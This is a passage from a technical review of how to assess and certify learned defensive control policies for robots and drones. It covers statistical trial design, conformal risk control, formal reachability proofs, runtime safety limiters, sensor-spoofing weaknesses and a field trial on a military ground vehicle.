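Some rules also allow testing to stop early. Jiang and Yang (2026) use one in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over how reliable a simulated landing controller might be, and update it with each result. They approve the controller once it is sufficiently likely to meet the requirement, reject it if this becomes too unlikely, and otherwise keep testing. They note that ten safe landings out of ten and 200 out of 200 give the same success rate but very different evidence. By the formula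 for clean runs, ten safe landings rule out failure rates above 25.9%, while 200 rule out rates above 1.5%.

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that a particular policy is acceptable, which a buyer wants to know and a confidence level doesn't provide. But the result depends on the prior. If the prior treats every failure rate as equally likely, the assessor needs 2,994 trials without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, almost the same number as a 95% confidence level requires. A more optimistic prior would require fewer trials, so the manufacturer shouldn't choose the prior. Checking after every trial also gives a bad policy more chances to pass during a lucky streak. The assessor should therefore simulate the whole procedure beforehand to see how often it approves policies that it should reject.

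### Sampling near the failure boundary

If an assessor spreads trials evenly over all conditions, many trials will go to cases where the outcome was never in doubt. In *ROBOGATE*, a company preprint, Kim (2026) instead concentrates trials around the conditions where success turns into failure. The experiments use simulated robot arms that pick up and put down objects.

Kim began with 10,000 trials of a Franka Panda arm, spread evenly over eight conditions such as friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. Kim divided the range of each of the five continuous conditions into ten intervals and looked for those in which 30% to 70% of trials succeeded. Kim then ran another 10,000 trials in the smaller region defined by these intervals, with extra ones for heavy, slippery objects. The arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread trials and 63.9% of the concentrated ones.

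Neither these two figures nor the combined figure of 48.6% estimates how often the arm would succeed in a factory, because all three depend on where Kim placed the trials. Suppose, for illustration, that a policy fails in 20% of missions in difficult conditions and 0.1% of all others, and that 5% of real missions are difficult. It would fail in about 1.1% of missions in the field, but in about 10% of trials if half of them were difficult. An assessor can correct for this by weighting trials to reflect how common their conditions are in the field. This requires knowing those frequencies, and it can't make up for untested conditions.

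Kim used the results to build a model that predicts which conditions cause failure. With the additional trials, the chance that this model rated a random failure as riskier than a random success rose modestly, from 75.4% to 78.0%. Kim reports the same 75.4% for 10,000 evenly spread trials and for 20,000, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from placing the trials well.

Kim also proposes a pass rule with five requirements, all of which a policy must meet:

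- at least 92% of grasps succeed
- no collisions occur
- the arm drops at most 3% of objects
- the average cycle takes at most 1.1 times as long as the baseline
- missed grasps are at most 1.2 times the baseline

Seven general-purpose learned models failed to complete any of the 68 scenarios in one test. One of them had no collisions and scored 49 out of 100 on a combined measure despite completing nothing. The same model had succeeded in 97.65% of tasks in a different simulator. A defensive policy could likewise avoid every collision by not moving, so the pass criteria should include both a collision limit and a minimum for useful work, and a combined score shouldn't replace either. Zero collisions in 68 scenarios is also limited evidence of safety. Even if the scenarios were a random sample, that result would rule out only collision rates above about 4.3%, at 95% confidence.

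For a defensive policy, the conditions to vary would include the size of the false offset, how quickly it grows, when the attack starts, how late the alarm comes and how close the nearest obstacle is. For critical violations, the boundary would also have to move, because the assessor needs to know where violations first appear, and a region where the policy fails in 30% to 70% of trials is far too dangerous to be of interest. Most trials run where violations first appear would end without one and reveal little, so it would probably help to record the smallest distance to an obstacle, which shows how close each trial came to a collision. Kim's sampling experiments used a scripted controller, and a learned policy may have small pockets of failure that ten intervals per condition would miss.

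### Deploy, reject or abstain

An assessment can also be inconclusive. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) let their procedure abstain in such cases, and a conventional controller then runs the process instead of the learned policy. They tested it on simulations of a papermaking line and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard benchmark based on a chemical plant.

The operator starts by writing a contract. It specifies the conditions expected in use, the highest acceptable probability of failure (ε, set to 5%) and the highest acceptable probability of a wrong deployment (α, set to 10%). The procedure then has four steps:

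1. **Search for the policy's failure boundary.** The software chooses test conditions that are close to the predicted boundary, still uncertain, and common under the contract.
2. **Predict the risk.** A neural network trained on other policies turns the search results into a risk score *r* between 0 and 1.
3. **Calibrate the prediction.** The researchers take 500 more policies and test each one on fresh scenarios drawn from the contract. They set *y* to 1 if a policy fails more often than ε, and to 0 otherwise. The prediction error is max(0, *y* − *r*), so only underestimated risk counts. They sort the 500 errors and call the 451st smallest *q*.
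4. **Decide.** The policy is fit to deploy if *r* + *q* is at most ε. The operator rejects it if *r* alone is above ε, and abstains in all other cases.

The calibration step is a form of conformal risk control, which uses errors on past cases to set a safety margin for the next one. It assumes the new policy is exchangeable with the 500 others, meaning nothing about how it was chosen sets it apart from them. If so, its error exceeds *q* at most 10% of the time. An unsafe policy passes only if its error exceeds *q*, so wrong deployments also happen at most 10% of the time.

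This guarantee limits the share of all assessed policies that are both unsafe and deployed, so a large share of the deployed policies could still be unsafe. With a 10% limit, if the procedure assesses 100 policies and deploys 20, ten of those 20 could be unsafe. If fewer than 10% of the assessed policies are unsafe, an operator could deploy every policy and still satisfy the guarantee.

Of the policies that the procedure deployed, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison. The procedure reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies. Its boundary search took an average of 152 simulated runs, while the alternatives took between 185 and 320. But the share of unsafe deployments rose to 7.2% when actual conditions differed from the contract by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. With regular recalibration, the share at a 30% difference fell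 to 9.2%.

A manufacturer would have to change a good deal to use this method for a defensive policy:

- The contract would have to include attacks, and someone would have to decide how common each one is.
- The manufacturer would need hundreds of comparable policies for the same robot. Jang and colleagues made theirs by varying the training settings and random seeds. A manufacturer could do the same, but it would submit its best policy, not a random one, and this breaks the assumption of exchangeability.
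- The 5% limit is much too high for critical violations. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, it would take 2,995 clean runs to show that one calibration policy is safe, or about 1.5 million runs for 500 of them.
- The definition of failure would have to be stricter. The researchers combine violations, worst-case behaviour and recovery time into one score with a maximum of 1 and a pass mark of 0.8. A violation rate of 30% costs only 0.15 points.
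- The robot would need a safe alternative for when the assessor abstains. A paper mill already has a conventional controller. On a robot, the alternative might be a simple rule such as stopping or landing, which would need its own tests.

### When an attacker picks the cases

A confidence bound limits the average failure rate over the mix of scenarios in the trials. It may provide very little information about the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for. Suppose an assessor draws 1,200 missions at random, and each has a 1 in 400 chance of including a particular attack. There is a 5% chance that none of them includes it, so the policy could complete all 1,200 without a failure even if that attack works every time.

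Testing each scenario separately solves part of the problem. With 50 scenarios and a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each, the assessor would need about 150,000 clean runs in total, which is feasible in a fast simulator. However, the results cover only the listed attacks, and running more trials cannot produce a bound for an attack that nobody has thought of.

A test labelled adversarial may not measure the worst case. In GS and colleagues' navigation task, one policy failed in about 25% of episodes when they added uniform random noise to its observations at a setting of 0.05. Under the attack they call adversarial, it failed in only about 3%, even at a setting of 0.06. The two scales may not be strictly comparable, but an attack that does less damage than random noise is not the worst case.

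Conformal risk control has the same problem. Its guarantee requires future conditions to resemble those in the contract, and an attacker has an incentive to change them. The unsafe share of 19.4% came from a mismatch that was not designed to cause harm.

What the trials can support is a separate bound for each attacker that the assessor's search has found.

### A proposed set of criteria

The criteria below combine these methods and are not an existing requirement. The figures are examples at 95% confidence. A policy would have to meet every criterion.

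| Criterion | Example of a limit | Example of sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical violations under attack | Below 1 in 1,000 in every scenario | 2,995 simulated missions per scenario without one, including missions against the strongest attackers found |
| Recovery rate | At least 90% in every scenario | No more than 12 failures in 200 missions per scenario |
| False activations | Fewer than one per 1,000 operating hours | 2,996 hours without an attack or a false activation |
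| Harm from a false activation | Critical violations in fewer than 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 forced false alarms without one |
| Response time | At least 99% of responses within the deadline | 299 attacks, all answered in time |
| Improvement over no policy | Fewer critical violations | Both tested on the same scenarios, with a lower bound on the improvement above zero |
| Improvement over a simple rule | More recoveries, and no meaningful increase in critical violations | The same comparison, with a margin for critical violations fixed in advance |

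The deadline for a response should depend on the robot's speed and surroundings. A drone flying at 12 metres per second towards a wall 5 metres away has about 0.4 seconds to respond. Dash and colleagues measure recovery time from the moment the detector raises the alarm. For a certificate, it should be measured from the start of the attack, because detection takes up part of the same 0.4 seconds.

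Distinguishing a policy that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 70% of the time takes about 356 independent trials per policy, according to *Physical AI*. Running both policies on the same scenarios usually reduces this number, since scenarios that are easy or hopeless for both don't affect the difference between them. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses such a comparison for teams of robots. A scenario scores 1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the reference policy succeeds, and 0 if both have the same result. The candidate passes if the lower bound on its average score is at least −0.05, so it may be up to five percentage points worse than the reference.

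A learned defensive policy should have to outperform a simple rule, because it adds complexity and new ways to fail. Suppose that in 1,000 scenarios the policy recovers in 60 where the rule fails, and the rule recovers in 20 where the policy fails. The measured improvement is four percentage points, with a lower confidence bound of about 2.5, so the policy passes this part of the comparison. Critical violations need a separate comparison with a different standard, because a rule that always lands the robot may never hit anything, and a learned policy can't improve on zero collisions.

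### Who should set the tolerable rate

In GS and colleagues' procedure, the client chooses the limit. This makes sense for mission success, because the client knows what a failed delivery or inspection costs. It makes less sense for injuries, because the people most at risk may be pedestrians or workers who had no part in the purchase, while the manufacturer and the client both save money if the limit is lax. It would be better for a regulator or a standards committee that includes representatives of those people to set the limit for critical violations. The assessor should check the result against the limit but not set it, since an assessor who depends on manufacturers for business has a reason to be lenient.

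The limit needs a basis as well as an owner. One option is to start from the harm that people already accept from similar machines and work backwards:

injuries per hour = attacks per hour × critical violations per attack × injuries per critical violation

Nobody can reliably predict the number of attacks per hour, so it would be safer to set the limit on critical violations per attack and not let the manufacturer relax it by arguing that attacks are rare.

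A manufacturer should assume that attacks are rare when it sets the limit on false activations, even though it should assume they are frequent when it sets the limit on violations. If attacks are rare, the policy spends nearly all its time in ordinary operation, where its false activations may cause more accidents than the policy prevents. Suppose a robot faces one attack in 100,000 hours, and the policy prevents an accident in 90% of attacks. It prevents 0.9 accidents per 100,000 hours. If it also activates falsely once in 1,000 hours, and one false activation in 100 causes an accident, it adds one accident per 100,000 hours. With these invented figures, people near the robot would be slightly safer without the policy.

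The cost of testing is a poor basis for either limit. If the budget covers only 300 trials and the policy passes all of them, the assessor can support a claim that the failure rate is at most 1%, and should put that figure on the certificate. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on how badly the robot could harm someone.

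## Mathematical proof and runtime limits on the policy's actions

Unlike trials, a mathematical proof can cover attacks that nobody has thought of, because it holds for every input in a stated region. The usual claim about a trained network is that its output *u*(*x*) stays within a stated limit for every input *x* in a region *X*. For a drone, *X* might contain every position reading within 5 metres of a given point, and the limit might be the steepest safe tilt. Because the network's parameters are fixed numbers, the network is one large formula, and software can sometimes prove or disprove the claim.

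### Interval propagation by hand

Take a toy policy with two inputs and one output:

*u* = 2·ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) − ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose *x*₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6, *x*₂ lies between 0.1 and 0.2, and the command must stay between −0.4 and 0.4. Interval propagation carries these ranges through the network one operation at a time:

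1. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and at most 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5.
2. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₂ is at least 0.5 and at most 0.8.
3. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged.
4. The command is at least 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4 and at most 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5.

The result is [−0.4, 0.5], so the proof fails even though the policy is safe. In this region the formula simplifies to *u* = *x*₁ − 3*x*₂, whose true range is [−0.2, 0.3]. *u* could reach 0.5 only if *x*₁ were 0.6 in the difference and 0.4 in the sum at the same time.

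The computed range always contains the true one, so a successful proof is valid. A failed proof is inconclusive, and an assessor shouldn't reject a policy because of it.

Verifiers can tighten the result by splitting the region. Treating *x*₁ from 0.4 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.6 as separate cases gives [−0.3, 0.3] and [−0.2, 0.4] by the same arithmetic, and the proof succeeds. Verifiers can also pass formulas in *x*₁ and *x*₂ through the network instead of ranges, which gives the exact answer here. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, the verifier must either bound the function between two straight lines or treat the two signs as separate cases. Splitting thirty such units by sign could produce more than a billion cases, which is why large networks are difficult to verify.

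### Reachability over many steps

A limit on each command doesn't keep a drone inside its geofence. To prove that, a verifier has to follow the whole loop, in which the network picks a command, the robot moves, and the new state becomes the next input. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write one step as

*x*(next) = *x* + (*F*(*x*) + *B*·*u*(*x*) + *ε*)·*δ*

where *F* describes how the robot moves without a command, *B* how the command affects it, *ε* is a bounded disturbance and *δ* is the length of the step. Reachability analysis starts from a set of possible states and computes a set that contains every state the robot could be in after one step, then after two, and so on. If none of these sets touches an unsafe state, the modelled robot is safe for that period.

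Each step's overestimate feeds into the next. If every step made the set 10% too wide, it would be about 117 times too wide after 50 steps. Early tools often had large errors of this kind, according to the survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026).

Akinwande and colleagues compared their verifier, CLIPPER, with five others on 12 standard problems. In four of the problems, the claim being verified seems to be false, because simulated runs violated it. The table shows CLIPPER's results on the other eight.

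| Task | Variables in the state | Network | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 layers of 20 units | 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Cart steadied by a rotating actuator | 4 | 3 layers of 100 | 20 s | Proved in 0.7 s |
| Simple car model reaching a goal | 4 | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | Proved in 79 s |
| Controlling the orientation of a rigid body | 6 | 3 layers of 64 | 3 s | Proved in 3.5 s |
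| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 865 s |
| The same task, adversarial training | 4 | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 106 s |
| Quadrotor reaching a set altitude | 12 | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | Not proved by any tool |
| Spacecraft docking within a speed limit | 4 | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | Not proved by any tool |

The quadrotor is the closest of these to the drones in the defensive-policy research, and no tool could complete a proof covering even five seconds of its flight, which is much shorter than one of SpecGuard's missions. The obstacle results are more encouraging, since the proof was about eight times faster for the adversarially trained network. That is a single comparison, but it suggests that a manufacturer who wants a proof should plan for it during training.

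On these problems, the robot's motion was harder to analyze than the network. In the simple car model, only seven of the 500 units had an undecided sign when the analysis began, and CLIPPER never had to split a unit in any of the 12 problems. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the forward calculation with a backward one.

Cameras make proofs much harder. Akinwande and colleagues also studied a simulated car that uses images to brake for an obstacle. Earlier researchers had divided the car's possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and left 3,868 undecided. CLIPPER settled 1,116 of those, leaving 2,752. Apparently 1,105 of the new proofs needed no analysis of the network, because drag alone would stop the car in time even if the network never braked.

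### Shields, barrier functions and switching controllers

Complete verification of realistic systems with learned components "remains out of reach", according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026). A manufacturer can instead put a simpler component, a runtime limiter, between the policy and the motors and prove properties of the limiter. The proof doesn't depend on the policy, so, unlike the performance trials, it remains valid when the manufacturer retrains the network.

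**A shield** uses a model of the robot and its surroundings to block or overrule unsafe actions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), software computes the risk of every action in every state of a small grid world and removes the actions whose risk exceeds a threshold, such as 1%. In another grid world, the shield assumed a worst-case adversary and permitted no risk, and the agent learned to reach its goal without being caught. This approach suits incident-response policies because they choose from short lists of actions.

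Limiting the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole mission. A policy with an independent 1% chance of failure at each of 100 steps would fail about 63% of the time. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) develops shields that limit the overall risk, though only within the assumed model.

**A barrier function** suits continuous motion. Let *h*(*x*) be the drone's distance from its geofence, positive on the inside. The limiter accepts a command only if

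*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*)·*h*(now), with *γ* between 0 and 1

With *γ* = 0.2, a drone 2 metres from the fence must still be at least 1.6 metres away after one step and 1.28 metres away after two, so it can approach the fence but never cross it. If the policy's command would break the condition, the limiter substitutes the nearest command that meets it.

The **Simplex architecture** pairs the learned policy with a simple trusted controller and switches between them. A monitor hands control to the trusted controller when the policy's actions could become unsafe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes a version that also hands control back once the robot is safe and stable. The trusted controller can recover the robot only from certain states, so the monitor must switch before the robot leaves them. If engineers can prove recovery only from a small set of states,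 the monitor will switch early and the learned policy will seldom control the robot.

In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues enlarge that set by choosing among several trusted controllers while the robot drives. Their system kept a path-following robot safe despite injected faults and protected a robot whose main controller was a network trained by imitation. They tested it in simulation and on hardware. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) notes that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, so an assessor can't simply reuse such a result for another robot.

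### A constraint solver in a cyber defender

*Constraints Satisfiability Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Dutta, Al-Shaer and Chatterjee, 2021) was an early attempt to combine a learned defender with formal checks. It simulated a network of 100 or 200 devices, such as a smart grid, in which detectors give each device a risk score. The detectors use energy, so the defender can't run them all at once. The defender's policy can change the alarm threshold, switch detectors on or off, wipe and reinstall ("reimage") suspicious devices, or do nothing.

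A constraint solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be met, checks each action before the defender carries it out. It looks for a way to perform the action that keeps expected energy use within a limit and leaves a minimum number of detectors running on every device. If there is none, the policy receives a penalty and proposes another action, and nothing happens on the network in the meantime. After an action, the defender checks the energy actually used and the loss from reimaging healthy devices, and the policy also receives a penalty if either exceeds its limit.

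The attackers tried to spread until they controlled half the devices. According to Dutta and colleagues, the trained defender defeated them in 99% of cases. Checking actions in advance increased the defender's average reward in every setting, by 17% to 70%.

The solver can guarantee only conditions that it can evaluate in advance, so Dutta and colleagues overstate their approach when they describe it as guaranteeing that the defender meets all requirements. The defender knows for certain whether a device was infected only after reimaging it, so the solver cannot guarantee that the defender will never reimage a healthy device. On a moving vehicle, the equivalent mistake might be restarting a healthy brake controller. The 99% figure comes from tests against three scripted kinds of attacker, and an assessor should treat it as a statistic.

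The later *Shielded Analysis* (2026) concerns how to certify that a system can be defended against an adversary. No one appears to have published trials on a real robot of a runtime limiter for an incident-response policy's actions.

### When the estimated state is false

All these proofs and limiters depend on the state *x*, which a real robot can only estimate. In the 12 benchmark problems, the network always receives the true state. If an attacker shifts a drone's measured position, a barrier function will keep the estimated position inside the geofence while the drone flies out.

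*Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on a real drone. An ordinary barrier-function limiter was supposed to keep the drone within 3 metres of the centre of a square area along each axis. The drone left the area when the researchers fixed one position reading at 2.5 metres, added 1.5 metres to it, or multiplied it by 0.25. Under the last attack, a drone 12 metres from the centre would appear to be at the boundary. Random noise did not push the drone out, so a manufacturer that tested the limiter only with noisy sensors could have concluded that it worked.

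A Simplex monitor or trusted controller has the same weakness if it reads the same estimate. Shields that allow for hidden states take a lot of computation. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds them in parts and reports handling environments a hundred times larger than other model-based methods can. Such a shield still needs a model of how the observations relate to the true state, and an attacker can change that relationship.

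### Independent sensing

Tan and colleagues' remedy is a limiter that does not depend on any single sensor. It receives eight measurements, two for each of the drone's horizontal positions and velocities, and is designed on the assumption that at most one is false. At each step, it leaves out each measurement in turn and computes which states fit the other seven, given the recent commands and a limit on ordinary noise. It then accepts only commands that are safe in every state that remains plausible. With this limiter, the drone returned to the permitted area and continued its route under every attack that had driven it out.

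The guarantee covers one false measurement, but an attack on one sensor may falsify more than one. A false satellite signal can shift both horizontal coordinates, which are two of the eight measurements. A signal that shifts both receivers equally could defeat this limiter as well as PX4's check. The flight trials didn't test this, because the researchers duplicated the output of one state estimator and altered one copy in software.

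The proof also assumes that a safe command always exists. When the limiter finds none, the drone receives a command to stop, which an attacker might trigger deliberately. *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) extends the theory to more general kinds of motion, but extending the theory can't make two similar receivers independent.

Different kinds of sensor would help more than duplicates of the same kind. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), duplicated components remain vulnerable to shared faults, and mixing algorithms or sensor types reduces that problem. Additional sensor types increase the robot's weight, power use and cost, and a camera that checks the satellite receiver is little use in the dark.

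### Bounded estimation error

Another approach is to accept that the state estimate is wrong and prove safety for every error up to a limit. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) writes the estimate as the true state *x* plus an error *e*, each part of which has a maximum size. It then computes every starting state from which some sequence of these errors would cause an accident.

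One study analysed a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. The study proved that the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stayed within limits that covered 99.68% of those seen in test images. When the limits were widened to cover 99.7%, the proof failed, and the analysis produced a sequence of errors that would take the aircraft off the runway. Adjusting two settings in the controller made the aircraft safe within the wider limits too.

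Their second example was a simulated rover whose position error grows in the dark. For a conventional controller, they compared the proof with random sampling of 10,000 runs from each starting state. Sampling missed many unsafe states that the proof found, because random errors rarely combine in the worst way.

The method requires a lot of computation for complex robots. The rover analysis used 100 grid points for each of three state variables and for time. At that resolution, a quadrotor with 12 state variables would need 10²⁴ points for the state alone.

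The limit on the error is also hard to justify for a defensive policy. Lin and colleagues took theirs from ordinary images in a flight simulator, and an attacker with a projector can cause larger errors. A larger limit may leave the robot no room to move. If the drone in Tan and colleagues' 6-metre-wide area could be wrong about its position by 3 metres in any direction, no position would be provably safe, and satellite spoofing can cause much larger errors. State reconstruction like SpecGuard's could reduce the error, but a proof requires a maximum error, and SpecGuard's published accuracy is an average over ten missions.

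### Limits on the command itself

A manufacturer can avoid relying on the estimate by limiting what the motors can do, regardless of what the policy orders. Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017), in *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, calculate how far to tighten a machine's physical limits so that no sequence of commands can bring it to a dangerous state. This works whether the bad command comes from a false sensor reading or from malware on the controller, as long as the attacker can't change the limits.

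In a small numerical example, the tighter limits reduce the maximum size of one command by about 3% and the other by about 28%. On a robot, such cuts could slow acceleration or weaken braking during ordinary work, and perhaps leave too little force for an emergency manoeuvre.

The method applies only to linear systems, whose response is proportional to the command, and it gives no limit for a machine that is unstable without active control, such as a balancing humanoid. It also can't keep a mobile robot inside a fixed area indefinitely, since a robot limited to 0.5 metres per second can still travel 30 metres in a minute. A speed limit is still useful because it reduces the force of a collision and gives people and other safeguards more time to react.

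For incident-response policies, the equivalent is a list of forbidden actions. A limiter could block commands to isolate the laser scanner that stops the robot, or to restart two brake controllers within the same minute. It would need only its own record of the commands it has passed on, so false sensor data couldn't affect it.

### Which properties to prove and which to test

An assessor can demand a proof when a property concerns only the software, or the software and a simple model of motion. Properties that depend on what an attacker can do to the sensors, or on how closely the model matches the robot, need tests. For example, in a case study of a robot arm for capturing space debris in the workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), requirements that seemed satisfactory in simulation turned out to have gaps when the researchers tried physical hardware.

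The assessor should also run the attack trials with the limiter on and record how often it intervenes. If the limiter constantly overrides the policy, the robot may stay safe, but there is little reason to install the policy.

The division below is a proposal, not an existing requirement.

| Property | Evidence to demand | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Every command stays within fixed limits | Proof, for the network or the limiter | The robot runs exactly the software that was analysed, and an attacker can't bypass it |
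| A small change in the inputs changes the command by no more than a stated amount | Proof for small networks, otherwise a search for counterexamples | The stated region of inputs |
| The limiter never passes a command that breaks its rule for the estimated state | Proof | The estimate is correct, or its error stays within a stated limit |
| The policy never isolates or restarts a protected component | Proof for the limiter | A complete list of protected components |
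| The robot stays in its permitted area for a stated time | Proof for simple motion models, otherwise tests | The motion model, and the limit on the estimation error |
| The estimation error stays within that limit during an attack | Tests with real interference | The attacks in the threat model |
| The detector raises the alarm in time | Tests | The attacks tried |
| The trusted controller can recover the robot | Proof for the model, plus tests on the robot | Sensors that the attack hasn't corrupted |
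| The policy restores the right component | Tests | The attacks and faults tried |
| The robot completes its mission | Tests | The mix of missions |

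## Trials on physical robots

Simulated trials and proofs both depend on a model of the robot, and an assessor needs to test the robot itself to find where the model is wrong. Physical trials are slow and expensive, and researchers have published few for defensive policies. In one, Madsen and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment ran an incident-response policy on a Milrem THeMIS, an unmanned tracked vehicle that Ukraine uses for casualty evacuation and route clearance.

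### The vehicle's mission and the reward

The vehicle had to reach a given point within a time limit. At random moments, the simulated attacker switched a component on or off, which could stop the vehicle, and the policy had to switch it back. The components in the first experiment were the brake, the generator and the high-voltage system. The policy could turn a component on, turn it off or do nothing. The second experiment added three kinds of data that the attacker could corrupt, including the vehicle's heading and trajectory, and gave the policy an action to correct each one.

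The reward depended on what the vehicle was doing:

- While driving, the policy earned 1 point per step, plus another point for doing nothing. Any other action cost 10 points.
- While stationary, it lost 1 point per step, and another for doing nothing.
- It earned 50 points for reaching the goal and lost 10 for running out of time.

The reward for a needless action while driving was therefore 11 points lower than for waiting, which discourages false activations. Madsen and colleagues warn that changing a component's state can damage it, but their reward has no separate term for damage or hard braking.

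They trained policies with two algorithms. Q-learning keeps a table with a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every action in every state, and updates it after each step:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* × [*r* + *γ* × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *s*′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available there. The learning rate *α* was 0.1, and *γ*, the weight on later rewards, was 0.9. The table becomes too large when there are many states and actions, so the other algorithm, a deep Q-network, uses a neural network to estimate the values.

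### Results in the simple simulator

In the simple simulator, the vehicle had to cover 800 steps within a limit of 1,800, with a 10% chance of attack.

| Components | Algorithm | Mean reward | Mean steps used | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Q-learning | −181.46 | 1,610.40 | 26 seconds |
| 3 | Deep Q-network | −107.67 | 1,586.74 | 23 minutes |
| 6 | Q-learning | −409.95 | 1,760.32 | 29 seconds |
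| 6 | Deep Q-network | −262.22 | 1,742.19 | 24 minutes |

The deep network did better in both experiments, but this is weak evidence. Madsen and colleagues describe the results as averages over three episodes. An average of three whole numbers must end in .00, .33 or .67, and only one of the eight averages does, so it isn't clear how many episodes each one covers.

The scores are also low. Under the published rules, an undisturbed drive to the goal earns 1,650 points. If one step in ten were attacked and each attack took one step to undo, the total would still be above 1,500. The trained policies took about twice the minimum number of steps, and with six components they came close to the time limit. Madsen and colleagues call both algorithms successful but don't report how many episodes reached the goal. Q-learning beat random actions, but they didn't compare it with a simple rule such as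 reversing the last change. With a working detector, that rule would probably be enough for this task.

### Two days on the vehicle

The vehicle's simulator runs in real time, at one to two minutes per episode, so 1,000 training episodes would take about 17 to 33 hours. The researchers therefore trained the policies in the simple simulator, then moved them to the vehicle's simulator and finally to the vehicle. They report that both algorithms worked in the vehicle's simulator but give no scores.

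In that simulator, an attack on the generator marked it as off and sent the vehicle a message to stop. When the policy marked the generator as on again, the vehicle resumed its route. The researchers used the same model on the physical vehicle. The trial therefore seems to have tested the messages and the drive system, but not how the vehicle behaves when a real generator stops and has to restart.

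Debugging took up most of the first of the two days. On the second, the vehicle accelerated, stopped completely when an attack arrived, and started again once the policy had responded. Attacks and responses followed each other so quickly that the vehicle alternated abruptly between accelerating and braking. The commands seemed to arrive instantly, but the vehicle's tracks took a moment to react, so it stood idle between commands, which it had not done in simulation.

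The trial shows that a policy trained on a very simple model can exchange messages with a real military vehicle and make it stop and go, but not that the policy can defend the vehicle. The attacks were random component changes, and the researchers assumed that something else had detected them. They didn't measure mission success or compare the two algorithms on the vehicle. The abrupt driving would also matter in use, since a vehicle that evacuates casualties has to carry them smoothly.

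### Later work by the group and others

The establishment had studied attacks before. In a 2024 study, Kaasen, Grov and colleagues explored how to disrupt a real military ground vehicle. The study was part of AInception, a project funded by the European Defence Fund. According to AIT's *AI Framework for Improving Cyber Defence Operations*, the project ran from December 2022 to November 2025, had 18 partners and aimed to build a prototype covering detection through automated response.

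The project later published *AInception scenario and storylines* (Thuv, Enemo and colleagues, 2025), which describes six military storylines, and *The AInception Dataset*, which contains logs from 15 simulations based on three of them. In one storyline, an intruder takes over a drone operator's computer and interrupts a border patrol. The logs could help someone build the detector that Madsen and colleagues assumed, but the group does not appear to have published another vehicle trial.

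Frazer-Nash and QinetiQ took part in a British programme on autonomous cyber defence that ended in March 2025. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) claims the first demonstration in the world of autonomous cyber defence in a representative military industrial control system. QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (2025) lists acceptance frameworks among the things that still need work before anyone deploys autonomous cyber defence agents.

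### What only hardware reveals

**Delay.** In a simulator that moves in steps, a response usually takes effect at the next step. On a robot, the sensor, the detector, the policy's computation, the internal network and the motors each add delay. A late command can be wrong by the time it takes effect, and the next command must then correct it, so the robot may swing back and forth.

A real motor delivers limited force, and less when the battery is low. A policy trained with ideal motors may command a turn or stop that the robot can't complete. Even when the robot can carry out each command, repeated hard braking may wear out the brakes or tip the load.

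SpecGuard's policy increased processor time only modestly, but an attack using malware or a flood of messages could overload the processor just when the detector and the policy need it. An assessor should therefore measure the slowest response on a heavily loaded computer as well as the average on an idle one.

When a bystander presses the emergency stop on a vehicle like the THeMIS, the vehicle halts with its brake on, which looks the same as an attack on the brake. A policy trained on the reward above loses points while the vehicle stands still, so if the detector raised a false alarm, the policy might command the brake to release. A hard-wired stop would still hold, but one that works through the same software messages as the policy might not. Madsen and colleagues don't report testing this. An assessor should press the stop before, during and after a defensive response, and check that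 only a person can reset it.

### From simulation to a closed range

Engineers can add these physical effects in stages, so that an early mistake doesn't wreck a vehicle. The sequence proposed below draws on common practice and the studies in this section.

| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Software in the loop | The robot's software, running on an ordinary computer | Wrong units or message formats; commands that fail |
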